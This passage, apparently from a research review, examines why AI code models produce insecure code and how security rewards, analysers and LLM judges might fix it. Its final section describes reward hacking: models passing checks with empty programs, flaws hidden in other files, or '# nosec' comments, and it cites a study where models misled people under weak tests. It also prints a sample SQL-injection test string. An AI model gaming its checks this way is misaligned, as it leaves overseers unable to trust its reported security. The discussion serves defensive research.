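int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the product is 4 more than 2^32, so a 32-bit calculation wraps it around to 4. The program then reserves room for one number and may write more than a billion. The proof assumes *n* can take any value, so it does not show that an attacker can choose it. Most modern machines also do the multiplication in 64 bits, where this value of *n* would not cause a wraparound. The 55.8 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the share of programs that somebody could attack.

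*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) found a far lower rate: 3.6 per cent of one model's answers to harmless prompts were vulnerable. These rates depend on the requests and the detector at least as much as on the models, so no single figure describes how secure generated code is. But current agents clearly still write vulnerable code on tasks where security matters and the request does not mention it.

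### Models that recognise flaws in their own code

Blain and Noiseux tested whether models write vulnerable code because they cannot recognise it. They took 89 programs with a proven flaw, generated from an earlier set of 50 requests, and asked the model that wrote each one to check it for vulnerabilities. The models judged 70 of the 89 programs (78.7 per cent) vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18.

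The researchers do not report including any safe programs in this test. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent, so some of the 70 may be warnings the model would give about any program. Asking for vulnerabilities also suggests that the program has some.

A test with newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, gives a similar result. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026) asked agents to complete functions in real C and C++ projects and then to review their vulnerable versions for bugs. The agents identified the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9 per cent of cases. This is better evidence that agents recognise vulnerabilities, because identifying the specific flaw is harder than saying that a program is unsafe.

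However, models have a limited ability to recognise vulnerabilities. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on finding and repairing vulnerabilities in whole repositories, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with a pass rate of 25.21 per cent.

The gap between a model's ability to write secure code and its ability to spot flaws in review is consistent with a reward that does not depend on security. If a vulnerable function and a secure one earn the same reward, training does not favour the secure one, even if the model can explain, when asked, how an attacker would exploit the vulnerable one.

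But the same gap could arise without any human feedback, so the self-review results don't identify its cause. Public code contains many unguarded calls to `malloc`, and public security guides explain why they are dangerous. A model that only imitates text could reproduce the calls when asked for code and the warnings when asked for a review. People show the gap too. In the password study by Yardim and her co-authors, most freelancers who had left passwords unprotected were able to protect them after a reminder.

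### Insecure code in the training data

The best reason to suspect the original training data is that models write vulnerable code before any preference training. *Hidden in the Comments* reports that the base version of Qwen2.5, which has had no such training, gave vulnerable answers to some harmless prompts. Human preference labels cannot have caused those flaws, although better labels might have removed some of them later.

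Blain and Noiseux also blame the training data for the missing memory checks, since most C code online lacks them. They did not examine any model's training data, so this is their interpretation.

Models also imitate the code they are given. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In the C and C++ projects, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing code was insecure. In a second setting, where one repository held separate web applications, the share of programs that both worked and were secure was only 3.4 points lower when the other applications were insecure than when there were no other applications.

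When the agents were asked to explain a vulnerable choice, their answer in 76.5 per cent of cases was that they had followed other code in the project. A model's explanation of its own choices may be wrong, but these answers agree with the experiment. The experiment shows the influence of code that an agent reads during a task, not of code it was trained on, but it makes the training-data explanation more plausible because both effects depend on imitation.

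*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) found that nine of 17 kinds of flaw appeared in scripts from each of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. A shared cause such as similar training data could explain this, but the study covered only nine scripts. Its AI reviewer could list at most five flaws per script and listed exactly five for each, so similar totals across the three products mean little.

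### Rewards from tests and requests that omit security

Code models now get much of their reward from tests of ordinary behaviour, which functions A and B both pass. Such rewards would produce the high functional scores and low security scores found in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but so would inattentive raters. The experiment by Wen and colleagues cannot separate these two causes, because it used easy tests to stand in for people.

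The security of a model's code also depends on what users ask for. If models wrote insecure code only because nobody had asked for secure code, a security instruction should fix most of it. The table compares three attempts at this.

| Study | Without a security instruction | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Andročec, 400 web applications | 20.1 scanner findings per application | 13.5 |
| Blain and Noiseux, 250 programs in each condition | 64.8% flagged | 60.8% flagged |
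| Shukla and colleagues, 100 revised programs per type of request | 158 flaws when asked for features, 124 for speed, 67 to "improve" the code | 38 flaws |

The last row comes from Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. They gave GPT-4o ten secure programs and asked it to revise each one ten times, with no human checking in between. Even when asked to improve security, the model introduced new flaws, often by misusing cryptographic functions or adding needless layers of protection.

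In Andročec's study, a paragraph of security instructions reduced high-severity findings in the agents' own code from 103 to 54, but the agents also installed about twice as many outside packages, which brought in more known vulnerabilities. Because the paragraph listed particular measures, such as parameterised queries and named hashing algorithms, and was longer than the ordinary request, the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from simply mentioning security.

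The instruction in *Broken by Default* made almost no difference. It told models to guard against integer overflow, the wrap-around described earlier, but memory flaws stayed about as common. Overall, ten fewer programs out of 250 were flagged with the instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. Leaving security out of the request therefore explains some flaws, especially missing settings that an agent readily adds when told to, but not all of them.

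These causes can also act together. A model may learn an insecure pattern from public code, keep it because neither tests nor raters penalise it, and use it because the user did not ask for anything else. It then makes more sense to ask how much changing one of these causes would improve the code than to ask which is the true cause.

### The same model before and after preference training

Measuring the effect of human labels would require comparing one model immediately before and after preference training. *Hidden in the Comments* has the nearest published comparison, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. On harmless prompts, 4.6 per cent of the base model's answers were vulnerable (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 6.4), compared with 3.6 per cent of the tuned model's (2.4 to 5.2).

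The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If anything, it suggests slightly safer code after tuning, which does not support the claim of harm. Even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of preferences, because instruction tuning also includes training on example answers and often other steps.

Comparing successive models is even less informative. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code in 15.0 per cent of cases on one benchmark, compared with 7.7 per cent for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper warns that the training data, the tuning and much else changed between generations.

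Further training can change how secure a model's code is, even when the training has nothing to do with code. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment that trained two models further on online comments. The models then wrote vulnerable code more often, although the functional correctness of their code stayed the same or improved. Hostile comments raised the vulnerability rate by a relative 34 per cent, more than twice the effect of harmless ones. If a model's code became less secure after preference training, the raters' judgements would therefore not be the only possible cause.

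Later training can change how secure a model's code is. *PurpCode* (2025) and *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) both report more secure code after training aimed at security.

### An experiment that would isolate human labels

A researcher could train several versions of one model on the same preference pairs, changing only the labels. The table compares each alternative with a version trained on ordinary human labels.

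| Alternative to ordinary human labels | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No further training | Whether preference training made the code more or less secure |
| Winners chosen at random | Whether the change depends on what raters preferred or on further training alone |
| Winners chosen by functional tests | Whether human labels affect security differently from tests |
| Human labels, corrected where an expert has shown that only one answer is vulnerable | How much difference the raters' missed flaws made |

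The last comparison is the most important. If correcting the labels made the model's code much more secure, the missing judgements mattered. If it made little difference, even though the dataset had enough pairs in which only one program was vulnerable, the cause was more likely something else.

Every version would then answer the same new requests, none of which would mention security. The researcher would attack the resulting programs and also run functional tests on them, because a program could resist every attack simply by doing nothing.

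A test of whether flaws had become harder to see would give reviewers a limited time to search programs from each version of the model, without telling them which version wrote each program. The types of flaw should be similar across versions, so that a difference in type is not mistaken for a difference in visibility. Some programs should be safe, so that reviewers gain nothing by flagging everything.

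The researcher would need about 1,400 independent programs from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 30 to 35 per cent. They would also need to train each version several times, since two runs with identical labels can produce somewhat different models. A university group could probably afford this with a small open model and a public dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference, though the experts' security labels would cost the most.

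## Where a security signal can come from instead

Expert labels would be the largest cost of that experiment, and a company would need far more of them to cover a whole training set. The table lists five sources of a security signal, any of which could supply the judgement that ordinary raters leave out. The raters would still decide which answers are useful.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
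|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | A program and a type of flaw to look for | Vulnerable or not, with a reason | Flaws outside the question |
| Rater with a model's critique | A program and a list of suspected problems | The rater's own judgement | Flaws the critique leaves out |
| Static analyser | Source code | Matches with known patterns | Flaws that fit no pattern |
| Attack test | A program that runs | Pass or fail | Attacks nobody wrote a test for |
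| Language model as judge | A request and one or two programs | A verdict or score | Subtle flaws in unfamiliar code |

### Specialists and a separate security question

Perry and colleagues recommended feedback aimed at security. The simplest way to collect it is to add a second question to the labelling form, asking which program is more secure. When the developers in CodePrefBench answered such a question, they seldom chose the wrong program, but they saw no difference in about three quarters of the pairs. A company could use the few answers that choose a program and treat the rest as missing labels, not as evidence that the two programs are equally secure. The form could also offer "I can't tell" beside "equally secure". Many raters might still choose "equally secure", since the developers in CodePrefBench were confident when they saw no difference.

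Reviewers seem to agree more about security when the question is narrower. In Firouzi and Ghafari's hand review of 1,080 programs, each task targeted one type of flaw, and the reviewers only had to decide whether that flaw was present. A doctoral student and a master's student did the checking under a faculty expert. One student read all the programs and the other read a sample of 108. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), whereas kappa for security in the Stanford experiment ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

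People with moderate training can apparently give consistent labels when told what to look for. For a request about a database, the labelling form could ask about SQL injection. Two people can still agree and both be wrong, and "secure" in this review means only that the program lacks the one flaw in question.

Firouzi and Ghafari also propose a system to get more use out of each expert judgement. It would store the experts' written feedback, once two reviewers had approved it, and retrieve it when a model writes similar code. They have not tested the system.

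### Raters helped by a model's critique

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of answers. Liu and colleagues explain that the training data included bugs inserted with human help, and that the critiques were meant to help paid raters give more precise feedback.

People preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases where the bugs were ones that language models had made on their own. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it reported some that did not exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

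This is early evidence that a critic can help paid raters notice more problems. It concerns bugs in general, so it does not show how many more vulnerabilities they would find. The 63 per cent figure also measures preference, and people can prefer a critique because it sounds convincing. A rater who believes a false alarm may mark down a safe program.

Later critic models often send their critiques to the model that wrote the code. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes critiques that help a model refine its own answers. The goal is automatic supervision. This takes less human time than helping a rater, but no person filters out the false alarms.

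More specific critiques may also lead to more secure code. GPT-4o wrote the 1,080 programs after criticising and revising its own drafts. Firouzi and Ghafari found that 64 per cent of programs were secure when the critique named particular lines, functions or changes, compared with 56 per cent when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs". The difference may arise only because GPT-4o wrote more specific critiques for easier tasks. Even so, a rater can check a specific critique, for example by typing in the name that the critic says will empty the student table.

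### What static analysers catch and miss

An analyser can label thousands of programs without fatigue. Firouzi and Ghafari compared two of them, Semgrep and CodeQL, with their reviewers' verdicts. In the table, recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the tool flagged, and precision is the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
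| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about as many safe ones, so the number it flagged was close to the number the reviewers judged vulnerable. CodeQL passed 80 per cent of the programs and missed two thirds of the vulnerable ones.

The published rates imply that CodeQL matched the reviewers on about 68 per cent of the programs, but the paper reports 61 per cent. For Semgrep, the rates imply 63 per cent, while the paper reports 65.

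Both analysers missed a flaw in a program that was supposed to redirect users only to addresses at example.com. The program checked each address with a text pattern. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass the check, but a browser treats everything before the @ as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o often offered the code as secure, but when the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks", it found the problem and fixed it.

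The error rates also suggest how well these tools would work if a company used them to label preference pairs. This estimate assumes that each pair has one vulnerable and one secure program, and that the tool's errors on the two are independent. A pair gets a label only when the tool flags exactly one of its programs.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
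| Semgrep | 37% | 15% | 49% | 72% |
| CodeQL | 30% | 7% | 63% | 81% |
| Both tools agree | 28% | 4% | 68% | 87% |

The last row closely resembles the developers' results in CodePrefBench, where they were right on 23 per cent of the pairs, wrong on 3 per cent and undecided on the rest. The programs were different, so the results don't show whether people or tools judge security better. But a label on which both tools agree takes almost no time to produce, while three developers' labels on a security pair took nearly half an hour.

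Such errors also recur. A tool with no pattern for a missing permission check will miss it in every program, so more data will not correct the error.

### Tests that attack the program

Function A passes the test with Maria, aged 20. It fails this one:

```javascript
addStudent(db, "Maria", 20);
addStudent(db, "Ann', 20); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --", 20);
// The table should now hold two students
```

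On a database that runs several commands in one call, function A leaves an empty table, while function B leaves two students, one with the attack text stored as a name. Failing this kind of test is strong evidence that code is insecure, because the attack worked. A pass is weaker evidence of security, since the test covers only the attacks someone thought to include.

Writing these tests takes skill, and the program has to run to be tested. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) considered even unit tests for ordinary behaviour too much work to write for the thousands of varied requests in their training set. Researchers therefore use attack tests mainly to evaluate models after training. One such collection, CWEval, checks whether each program works and whether it is secure.

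### Language models as judges

The highest published scores for judging security come from language models. Liu and colleagues gave models the same CodePrefBench pairs that the developers had judged and asked which program in each pair was better by a stated criterion.

| Judge | Security score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 99.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 68.9% |
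| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 97.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 59.2% |
| Three developers | 59.7% | 84.9% |

These 2024 models were much better than the developers at picking the secure program but much worse at picking the one that worked, perhaps because the developers could run the code. A company that used only the models or only the developers as judges would get worse judgements of either correctness or security.

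Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low mostly because it left many pairs undecided. It was undecided on about 55 per cent of the pairs and chose the vulnerable program in only about 1 per cent, by the same calculation used for the developers.

The judges also needed a stated criterion. When it was left blank, the security scores of the two small judges that Liu and colleagues had trained fell by 13.2 and 19.5 per cent. A general criterion recovered most of the loss, giving scores of 92.3 and 91.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 and 91.8 per cent for a security criterion.

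Comments also affected the smaller judge, which scored only 79.2 per cent on security when it was trained and tested on code with comments. They made almost no difference to the other judge.

### Why the high scores may flatter the judges

The CodePrefBench pairs are unusually well suited to language-model judges. Every flaw in them matched a pattern that an analyser could already detect, and models' training data includes a great deal about such patterns. Because GPT-4o wrote the repairs, a judge could also score well partly by preferring code in the style of a language model, and Liu and colleagues note that models tend to favour their own output. The judge also saw both versions side by side, so it could find the relevant line by comparing them.

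Harder tests give much lower scores. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) cites results on PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. The judge sees one function at a time and has to classify both versions correctly. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, did so for 12.9 per cent of the pairs. It called both versions vulnerable in 54.3 per cent, both safe in 24.5 per cent, and got them the wrong way round in 8.3 per cent. When it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right about 61 per cent of the time.

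Wu and colleagues found that models newer than GPT-4 also performed poorly. They averaged F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, over four collections of vulnerable and safe code.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 75.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.6% | 88.4% | 65.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' own 8B model | 59.4% | 81.2% | 67.9% |

If half the programs in a collection are vulnerable, a judge that flags everything has a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 66.7. All three models score close to that. On the same assumption, GPT-4.1 would flag roughly half of the safe programs.

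The strongest current models may do better than any of these. Even so, a score above 95 per cent on CodePrefBench is good evidence only about textbook flaws in short Python programs.

### A reward model trained on vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues' 8B model is part of SecCoderX, which uses such a judge to train code models. SecCoderX uses collections of real vulnerabilities and their repairs in two ways, one of which is to train the judge. The judge receives a program and the type of flaw to look for, reasons about the code and labels it "vulnerable" or "secure". Including the flaw type in the input raised the judge's average F1 from 64.0 to 67.9.

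The other use is to produce requests. A language model infers what sort of project each vulnerable snippet might come from, then writes a realistic request that is likely to lead to code with the same flaw. This gave 24,000 requests covering 24 types of flaw and five programming languages.

The code model then answers the requests and earns

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{sec}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{sec}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + s)$$

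The format reward is 1 if the answer is marked as code. The security reward is 2 if the judge finds the named flaw absent, and 0 otherwise. The length reward compares the program with the one the model would have written before training. It is 1 if the new program is between 30 per cent shorter and 50 per cent longer, and −2 if it is less than half as long. The last quantity, *s*, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. The table shows three worked cases, with *s* set to 0.8 for the repaired program and 0 for the empty one.

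| Answer | Format | Security | Length | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, same length as before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Judged secure, same length as before | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Empty program | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |

The length reward keeps the model from learning to write empty programs. If only format and security counted, an empty program would earn 3 and a vulnerable program would earn 1.

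SecCoderX runs no tests during training. As a rough substitute, it encourages working code by keeping the program similar to the earlier version. A function that swapped two variables, such as name and age, would not be penalised, because the structural comparison ignores variable names.

### Effects on security and on working code

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with two earlier methods. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on examples of secure code, and ProSec uses preference training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. The figures are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two benchmarks. In the last column, a secure program counts only to the extent that it works.

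| Version | Secure | Works | Secure and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX made the code somewhat more secure with almost no loss of functionality. The earlier methods greatly reduced functionality and, in this comparison, improved security little or not at all. The model's score on a general programming test rose slightly with SecCoderX, from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent.

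The researchers also repeated the training without the security reward. The share of secure programs was 6 points lower, about where it had started, and the share of working programs was 3.4 points higher. Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the improvement in security, even though the judge makes many mistakes.

The size of the improvement differs between the two benchmarks. On CyberSecEval, which looks for known patterns and used a language model to rate function, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose from 32.0 to 37.3 per cent. On CWEval, which runs tests, it rose only from 32.9 to 34.3 per cent. CWEval's percentages for security alone are consistent with 40 secure programs out of 119 before training and 46 after, a difference that could be due to chance.

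### Scoring code step by step

A single verdict on a long program doesn't identify the line at fault. SecCodePRM addresses this with a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer. A step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. Yu and colleagues built the labels mainly by comparing vulnerable functions with their repairs. They labelled a step vulnerable if the repair changed it and secure otherwise.

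This works well for function A, where the repair replaces the flawed line. A missing check is harder to handle, because the vulnerable version contains no line to mark.

The model scores each step from −1 to 1 by subtracting the probability that it is vulnerable from the probability that it is secure. The score for the whole program is an average that gives low-scoring steps more weight. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7, their plain average is 0.33, which looks acceptable. With weights proportional to *e*<sup>−score</sup>, the average is −0.24, because the two high scores no longer outweigh the low one.

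In the main experiments on writing code, the system used the scores to rank the code model's candidate answers and pick the best one, not to train the model. On CWEval, this raised the share of first choices that worked by 11 points and the share that were both working and secure by 13. On a general programming benchmark, results were one to two points better than with ordinary ranking. The method needs extra computation at every use, since the model has to write 10 or 20 candidates.

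SecCodePRM's performance as a vulnerability detector varies widely with the test data. It classified 96.8 per cent of the PrimeVul functions correctly but only 72 per cent of those in SVEN, a smaller, hand-labelled collection. On very long programs, its F1 was 59 per cent. A detector that had learned to recognise vulnerabilities in general should probably vary less, so some of the PrimeVul result may come from features specific to that collection.

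Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, go further and reward individual tokens. A teacher model picks out the tokens that implement a protection, and each earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty over the whole program. With this training, the share of C and C++ tasks in CWEval for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote working and secure code rose from 28.9 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin, because these percentages match just 15, 20 and 14 programs out of 52.

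The same study shows why security should not be measured alone. SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs on another benchmark from 75.9 to 87.2 per cent, but the share of C and C++ tasks for which the code was both working and secure fell from 28.9 to 19.2 per cent.

### Imitating secure code or preferring it

A company with reliable pairs still has to choose how to train on them. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared two methods. They inserted vulnerabilities into correct solutions to programming problems, which gave them 3,145 pairs in which the better answer was known. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the secure answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) used both answers in each pair.

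| Training | Secure answers, average of six models |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| DPO | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 87.0% |

Fine-tuning improved all six models by 13 to 17 points, while DPO alone added at most 3.5. Correct security labels were therefore not enough, because DPO, the usual way of training on preferences, made little use of them.

Yin and colleagues explain this with an example of three possible answers that fits the student table well. The training data contain one pair, in which function B beats function A. The third answer, which puts the values into the text with `${name}`, is also open to injection but appears in no pair.

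| Answer | Probability before | A possible result of perfect DPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Function B | 30% | 20% |
| Function A | 20% | 0% |
| `${name}` version | 50% | 80% |

DPO trains the model only to make function B far more likely than function A. The result meets this objective completely, even though vulnerable answers have risen from 70 to 80 per cent. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce function B itself, so a perfect result would give function B a probability of 100 per cent.

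The gain may be overstated, because the security rate does not count whether a program works. The models may also have become safer partly by writing a different kind of program, since the training examples were solutions to algorithm problems, which rarely call risky functions. The poor results of SafeCoder and ProSec in the SecCoderX comparison show that either type of training can make a model worse at writing working code.

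### A security reward that never changed

A security signal has no effect if every program gets the same score. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model with the reward

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

The functional score gives partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something, and full credit for passing all the tests. The security score comes from Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and falls when Bandit finds a problem.

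The pilot evaluation used 20 requests for each version of the model, and Bandit found no security issues in any program. The security score was therefore always 1, which added 0.4 to every reward. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between attempts, and adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

The tasks explain much of this. They were competition problems, in which a program reads numbers and prints an answer. The programs had no database, password or file path to mishandle. More than half the programs from the starting version did not even parse as Python, yet these also received full marks for security. The pilot does not show whether a security reward helps. Sijwali and Saha say that the security term did not distinguish between the versions, and they plan larger tests. SecCoderX avoids this problem by generating requests that are likely to produce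 both vulnerable and secure answers.

### A weighted sum or a requirement

The formula in SecureCodeRL is a weighted sum, so a good functional score can make up for a bad security score. The alternative is to make security a requirement, so that a program that fails the security check scores zero and any other program receives its functional score. The table shows both methods applied to requests for the function that adds a student.

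| Program | Functional score | Security score | Weighted sum | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function B | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Function A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Unfinished function with a prepared statement | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Empty program | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

Early in training, a model may write function A once and make three unfinished attempts with prepared statements. The average weighted sum is then 0.54. Function A scores 0.60, above the average, so training makes string joining more likely. Under the requirement, the average is 0.15 and function A earns 0, so training makes string joining less likely.

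Changing the weights only partly solves this. Function A scores higher than the unfinished attempt until security counts for more than 44 per cent of the reward. Above 50 per cent, the empty program also scores higher than function A, so training could teach the model to write nothing.

The weakness of a requirement is that a false alarm removes a secure program's entire reward, however well it works. With Semgrep's error rates from the 1,080 programs, this would happen to about a third of secure programs, while nearly half of the vulnerable ones would earn full marks. Function B would still earn more on average, by 0.68 to 0.46. The weighted sum would also favour it, but by only 0.87 to 0.78. The main danger is that false alarms follow patterns the model can learn. A tool that flags SHA-1 everywhere would teach the model never to use it, even where it is harmless. And if every attempt fails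 the check, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing.

The same idea works for preference pairs. If both programs work and a check finds a flaw in only one, the other is labelled as preferred, whatever the raters said. If it finds no flaw in either, the raters' choice stands. If it finds flaws in both, the pair is best left out, because training on it would reward a vulnerable program.

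Even a poor check could help. In the earlier forced-choice example, raters picked the secure program in 45.2 of 100 pairs, and the reward model learned a slight preference for vulnerable code (*d* = −0.19). If the two analysers overruled the raters whenever they agreed on a flaw in just one of the programs, then at the rates calculated above, the analysers would settle 28 pairs correctly and 4 wrongly, and the raters would decide the other 68. The secure program would then win about 59 pairs, and *d* would be about +0.35. This assumes that the flaws the analysers find are no easier for raters to notice than the rest. If raters already notice those flaws, the gain would be smaller.

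### Models that learn to satisfy the checker

A model can learn to pass any check used as a reward without doing what the check was meant to ensure. The crudest way is to write an empty program. A subtler way is to write code with a flaw the tool cannot detect, for example by having a helper function in another file assemble a query. Bandit also skips lines with the comment `# nosec` unless its user turns this off, so a model could get a clean report by adding that comment.

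A model used as a judge can also be misled by patterns in its own training data. Yu and colleagues found that the vulnerable programs in two common datasets were up to three times as long as the safe ones, and they excluded both datasets so that their model would not learn to treat length as a sign of vulnerability. A code model trained against a judge that treated length this way would learn to write short programs. Liu and colleagues suspect that reassuring comments might also sway a judge. A fixed bonus for every protective token, as in the method of Quan and colleagues, could lead a model to add checks that do nothing.

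None of these studies reports that a model learned to hide vulnerabilities from its checker. The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' experiment on ordinary bugs, in which the model misled people less when its reward depended on all the tests instead of two easy ones. This suggests that a broader check is safer.

The best protection is to keep some checks out of training. A company could use one analyser and a model judge to reward a model, then evaluate it with attack tests that were not used in training and have specialists review a random sample of its code. If scores improve steadily on the training checks but not on the others, the model is learning to pass the training checks without writing more secure code. Specialists would then need to review only a few hundred programs instead of producing hundreds of thousands of labels.
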